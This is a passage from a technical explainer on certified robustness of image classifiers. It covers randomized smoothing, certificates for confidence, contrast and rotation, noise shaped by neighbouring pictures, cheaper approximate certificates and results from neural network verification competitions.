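If conditions keep changing, the guarantee applies to the average loss since monitoring began, so the alarm reacts slowly to late problems. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 10,000 pictures, the running average takes another 5,000 pictures to reach 10%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and reacting to the first alarm. Testers then judge the procedure by its average time to a false alarm and its average delay in detecting a real change.

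Monitoring also needs true labels for at least some pictures, though they may arrive late. A person who inspects a sorting machine's rejects can provide them.

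## Worst-case certificates for noise, contrast and rotation

Researchers usually obtain worst-case certificates for large image networks by randomized smoothing, which replaces the network's prediction for a picture with a vote over its predictions for many noisy copies of that picture.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula on which most later work builds. Their procedure has four steps:

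1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture 100 times and note the class that the network predicts most often.
2. Draw the noise another 100,000 times and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound $p$ on the class's true vote share that holds with 99.9% confidence. This is the Clopper–Pearson calculation from the section on failure probabilities.
4. If $p$ exceeds one half, return the class and a certified radius. Otherwise return no answer.

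The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No change to the picture with a Euclidean length below 0.58 can then alter the result of the vote. In practice $p$ is slightly lower than the observed share, so 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a radius of 0.57. With 99 votes out of 100, the radius would be only 0.34.

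To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone moves the picture by a distance $r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the vote share falls most if all the network's errors lie in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary. Even then the share is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, this is 87% at a distance of 0.3, 63% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.58, where the majority may change. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier, and the radius equals the distance that Ford and colleagues' formula gives for an error rate of 1%. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the network might have a linear boundary at that distance.

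The tester can certify a larger radius if they also know that no other class gets many votes. If the runner-up's share is at most $p_B$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. A winning class with 60% of the votes has a radius of 0.06 if another class may have the remaining 40%, but 0.19 if no other class has more than 10%.

Real networks are often more robust than the worst case a certificate assumes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and changed its prediction within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the pictures they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%.

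The number of draws sets a ceiling on the radius. If all 100,000 votes agree, $p$ is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8$\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$. A radius of 4$\sigma$ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5$\sigma$ takes about 24 million. Stronger noise raises the ceiling but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even for networks trained on noisy pictures, as these were. The best results on ImageNet show the trade-off:

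| Noise $\sigma$ | Certified radius | Right without any change | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Each certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer draws, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 draws.

### What the radius covers

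This method uses noise to build the certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover noise of that strength. On a 224-by-224 colour picture, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a length of about 97, roughly 167 times the certified radius of 0.58. A typical draw would fit inside that radius only if $\sigma$ were below 0.0015, which is less than half of one brightness level. A CIFAR-10 picture has fewer pixel values, so the limit is about 0.01, but even the mildest noise in CIFAR-10-C is four times as strong.

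A smoothed classifier may still cope well with visible noise, and a probabilistic argument can show it. Suppose pictures arrive with noise of standard deviation 0.10, and smoothing adds noise of 0.25 to each copy before the vote. The variances add, so the network sees copies with a total noise level of 0.27. If it misclassifies 1% of these copies, the majority can be wrong on at most 2% of draws of the incoming noise, because a wrong majority requires at least half of the votes on a picture to be wrong. If the decision boundary were flat, the true rate would be about one in five billion.

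The radius covers very little contrast change or rotation. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture have a standard deviation of 0.25, lowering the contrast to a factor of $c$ moves the picture by about $13.9\,(1-c)$. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers factors down to 0.96, whereas the mildest setting in CIFAR-10-C is 0.75. Small rotations can exceed the radius by even more. Kalita and Singh found that turning an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture by 2 degrees moved it by 15.2.

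Low contrast also shrinks the certified radius around the picture the classifier receives. The linear classifier in the section on contrast scored −4 on a picture at full contrast and −1 at a factor of 0.4, so the picture's distance from the boundary, and with it the certified radius, falls to a quarter. Gaussian noise leaves a linear classifier's average score unchanged, so it should reduce the average radius less. The noise training that smoothing needs may add to the problem at low contrast, since Ford and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network was right on only 19% of pictures at the strongest contrast reduction.

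### Certifying confidence

Randomized smoothing counts the network's prediction on each noisy copy of an image as one vote, whether the network gives the winning class 51% or 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, compared the certified radii of smoothed CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with their softmax confidence and found very little correlation. Some images had a radius above 0.9, close to the maximum, but a confidence below 0.1.

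Their alternative is to average the network's softmax outputs over the noise and predict the class with the highest average. The simplest certificate uses only that average, $e$. Within a distance $r$ of the picture, the average output for the class is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(e) - r/\sigma)$. With $e = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $r = 0.25$, the guaranteed average is only 0.44. The bound is low because it must also hold for a network that outputs 1 on 80% of the draws and 0 on the rest.

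The method can do better by using the whole distribution of outputs. For a series of thresholds $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$, let $p_j$ be a lower bound on the share of draws with an output of at least $s_j$. With $s_0 = 0$, the average output at a distance of up to $r$ is at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - r/\sigma\big)$$

Suppose half of the draws give 0.7 and the other half 0.9. The average is again 0.8, but the guaranteed value is now 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.73. That figure assumes the shares are known exactly. With 100,000 draws at 99.9% confidence, each share can be off by 0.6 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee to 0.68.

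This uncertainty is the main drawback of certifying confidence. Even if every draw gives an output of almost 1, the method can guarantee an average above 0.5 only up to a distance of 2.5$\sigma$, compared with 3.8$\sigma$ for plain votes. It can guarantee an average above 0.9 only up to 1.2$\sigma$, or 0.31 for $\sigma = 0.25$. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, using the distribution still certified far more pictures than using the average alone.

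They also certify the average margin. When the winning class is the true one, this is the average misclassification score with its sign reversed. A positive average margin guarantees that the winning class has the highest average output.

The simple certificate can also rule out confident errors at distances where ordinary errors are possible. If the true class has an average output of $q$, the wrong classes share $1-q$, so the misclassification score of the averaged outputs is at most $1-2q$ and can't exceed 0.5 if $q$ is at least 0.25. This extends the radius by 0.67$\sigma$. For an average output of 0.9 and $\sigma = 0.25$, there is no error within a distance of 0.32 and no confident error within 0.49.

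These guarantees apply to the averaged output, so an average of 0.9 still allows the original network to make a completely confident error on one noise draw in ten. Kumar and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't guarantee calibration. If the network is confidently wrong about a clean image, the certificate shows only that it will stay confidently wrong on nearby images.

### Smoothing the contrast factor

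Contrast change has a single parameter, so the vote can use random contrast factors instead of random pixel noise. *TSS* does this with the logarithm of the contrast factor, $k = \ln c$. Successive contrast changes multiply their factors (0.8 followed by 0.5 gives 0.4), so their logarithms add, as pixel changes do, and the radius formula applies to $k$.

If $k$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the winning class gets at least 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51, which covers every factor from 0.60 to 1.67. The certified range is wider than a typical draw because $k$ is a single random number, whereas pixel noise spreads its length over thousands of directions.

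The contrast change in *TSS* multiplies all pixel values by the factor, so it also changes the brightness. The formula from the introduction keeps the mean, but under both definitions, two contrast changes in a row equal a single change by the product of their factors. Clipping breaks this property when contrast rises. In a picture with a mean of 0.5, a factor of 1.5 should take a pixel from 0.9 to 1.1, but a camera stores 1.0. A pixel that started at 0.83 is also stored as 1.0, so reducing the contrast later can't restore the difference between them. The certificate therefore fits reduced contrast better than raised contrast.

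Adding a brightness shift complicates the proof, because changing the contrast also changes the relative strength of the random brightness shifts in the vote. *TSS* corrects for this by lowering the vote share before applying the formula. For example, at a contrast factor of 0.6, a share of 99% counts as 88%.

The table gives results for 500 images from each dataset, with contrast and brightness varied together. The attacks searched for the worst setting but could miss it, so the certified figure is always lower than the attack figure.

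| Pictures and range | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50% | 93.2% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±40% | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, ±40% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

This robustness reduces accuracy only slightly. For contrast alone on ImageNet, smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.4 certified 63.6% of pictures. The smoothed classifier was right on 71.4% of unchanged pictures, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network.

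A related network, trained on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, also did well on corruptions that the certificate doesn't cover. It correctly classified 67.4% of CIFAR-10-C pictures at the highest severity, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet-C, AugMix was more accurate, with 25.7% against 21.9%.

### Rotation and the interpolation error

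The same method fails for rotation because interpolation means that two rotations in a row don't exactly equal a single rotation. *TSS* therefore goes back to adding pixel noise, and does so at many angles. Each tested picture gets a certified radius. The whole range of angles is safe if the smoothed classifier predicts the same class at every tested angle and every rotated picture in the range is closer to one of the tested pictures than the smallest radius.

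Suppose rotating a picture by 0.1 degrees moves it by at most 0.5, and the smallest radius is 0.58. Then angles spaced 0.2 degrees apart are close enough, and 301 of them cover the range from −30 to 30 degrees.

The difficult part is proving how far the picture can move between two tested angles. *TSS* divides each gap into smaller steps, measures the distance at each step and adds a limit on how much the squared distance can change in between. This limit depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels and on each pixel's distance from the centre. The calculation is fast because it doesn't involve the network. For CIFAR-10, with 556 tested angles and 200 finer points per gap, it took under 2 seconds per picture. The votes take longer because each tested angle can need up to 10,000 draws, although the program stops as soon as one angle fails.

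| Pictures and range | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 11.0% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65.4% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 21.4% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was hardly more accurate under attack than the ordinary network. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unrotated pictures from 74.4% to 46.2%. The pixel noise caused these losses. With $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy on unrotated pictures was 55.6%, but only 9.8% of pictures had a certificate. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy was only 32.2%, and still only 20.0% of pictures had a certificate.

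Fischer and colleagues use random angles in a two-layer vote. The outer layer rotates the picture by, say, 200 random angles. At each angle, the inner layer adds random pixel noise thousands of times and takes a majority vote. Because of interpolation error, rotating a picture twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by the total angle. If the inner vote is robust to this error, the outer vote behaves as if rotations combined perfectly, and the radius formula gives a certified range of angles. With 200 angles and 10,000 noise draws per angle, one certificate for a handwritten digit takes 2 million network evaluations.

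Without the inner layer, the vote is only a heuristic. In one test, an attack rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30 degrees, using the worst of 100 random angles for an ordinary network. That network classified 26% of the pictures correctly, and the vote over angles classified 85% correctly. An attack aimed at the vote itself might have reduced its accuracy further.

With the inner layer, a bound on the interpolation error for each test picture gave these results:

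| Pictures | Certified for 10° | Certified for 30° |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 29% | 16% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the published one contained a programming error. The ImageNet certificate formally holds only against attacks that try random angles, because the full error bound took too long to compute for large pictures and Fischer and colleagues estimated it from random angles instead. On CIFAR-10, *TSS* certified almost three times as many pictures for ±30 degrees. An earlier method, DeepG, which follows ranges of pixel values through the network, certified 62.5% of pictures for ±10 degrees but only 10.6% for ±30.

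### Certifying a picture that is already rotated

A deployed classifier may receive a picture that is already rotated, and it doesn't have the original. A certificate for pixel changes still holds in this situation. If the received picture has a certified radius of 0.58 and the original lies within 0.58 of it, both get the same label. The same argument fails for rotation because rotating the received picture back doesn't restore the original. A test like the one in *TSS* measures the share of upright test pictures that keep their label over the whole range of angles, but it doesn't certify a new picture that arrives at an unknown angle.

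Fischer and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to find a bound on the interpolation error that holds for nearly all pictures. A certificate for a new picture is then valid if the bound holds for that picture, as it does for 99% of pictures in most of their tests. With this method they certified 85% of handwritten digits and 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures for 30 degrees of rotation. They also certified 50% of pictures in a ten-class version of ImageNet, again only against random angles.

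The other solution works backwards from the received picture to all the originals that could have produced it. Each received pixel is a weighted average of up to four original pixels, and each original pixel lies between 0 and 1. In one example with an angle between 23 and 26 degrees, these facts limit one original pixel to between 0.73 and 1. The program computes such limits for every pixel, then computes the largest interpolation error for any original within them.

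This certifies the individual picture, but the limits are often wide. The reported results cover only handwritten digits. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the classifier was right on 82% of attacked digits, and for 81% the method proved that the rotated digit had the same label as the unseen original. Each digit took about 25 seconds.

### Noise that follows the data

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the noise according to how the 500 pictures most similar to the input differ from each other. They add more noise in directions where these neighbours vary more, and none where they don't vary. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If the neighbours have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in some direction, the region extends $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in that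 direction.

The test used 100 photographs of faces and a network that detects smiles. The table gives the share of photographs that the network classified correctly and with enough votes for a certificate.

| $\sigma$ | Ordinary noise | Noise shaped by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

The same $\sigma$ can mean different amounts of noise in the two columns. If the neighbours' pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, shaped noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ changes each pixel by only about 0.1. The fair comparison would then be 92% against 72% rather than 45%. Niazi and colleagues also used networks that weren't trained on noise, which puts ordinary smoothing at a disadvantage.

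More importantly, the certified ellipsoid is flat, because differences among 500 pictures span at most 499 directions and it has no thickness in any other. Almost every draw of Gaussian pixel noise therefore falls outside it, however weak the noise. It may also exclude rotations and contrast changes, because the similar photographs may all be upright and well lit.

The proof also assumes that the noise shape stays the same as for the original picture when the picture changes. A system that receives only the changed picture would look up different neighbours and use a different shape, which the certificate doesn't cover. The paper cites earlier work showing that input-dependent noise can invalidate a certificate unless the noise varies slowly with the input.

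### Cheaper certificates

To reduce the computation that smoothing requires, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most certificates with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use a small set of unlabelled images to set the threshold so that the test rarely approves a prediction that a perturbation could have changed.

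The ImageNet experiment used noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, for which a vote share of 61% is enough. Full smoothing with 2,000 network evaluations certified 70% of pictures. The quick test approved 56% with 51 evaluations, 50 of which were used only to choose the label. Running the full certificate on the pictures that failed the quick test raised the share approved to 72%, with 829 evaluations on average.

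This method is less demanding, but its guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of all pictures pass the test even though a perturbation has changed their label. Since the test approves 56% of pictures, these wrong approvals could make up as many as 9% of the approved pictures. The guarantee doesn't apply to any individual picture or class, so all the failures could involve one kind of picture. It holds for the worst perturbation within the radius, as long as the original pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. One version of the method has to keep the rate of wrong approvals on the calibration pictures below 2.7% to allow for such perturbations.

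### Verification without sampling

Verifiers are programs that try to prove a property of a network from its weights, without the chance of error that comes with random sampling. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, computes linear functions that bound the network's outputs over all allowed inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one.

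Neural network verification tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN finished first of 13 tools in the 2026 contest, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. A typical task consists of one picture, one network, a limit on the change to each pixel and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The ranking doesn't measure how robust the networks are.

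Even these proofs depend on how computers round numbers. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds every result, and two programs can round differently. A picture very close to the decision boundary may therefore count as an error on one computer and not on another. The 2026 rules fix one reference program and accept a counterexample as proof of an error only if it produces the error in that program without any tolerance. Counterexamples that miss by no more than 0.0001 earn full points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't establish a network's true output.

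Contrast change suits verifiers. If the contrast formula becomes the first layer of the network and the picture is fixed, the only input is the factor $c$, so the verifier has to split just one interval. For rotation, the curves of pixel value against angle have kinks, which make linear bounds looser. A verifier can cover Gaussian noise only up to a chosen cut-off.
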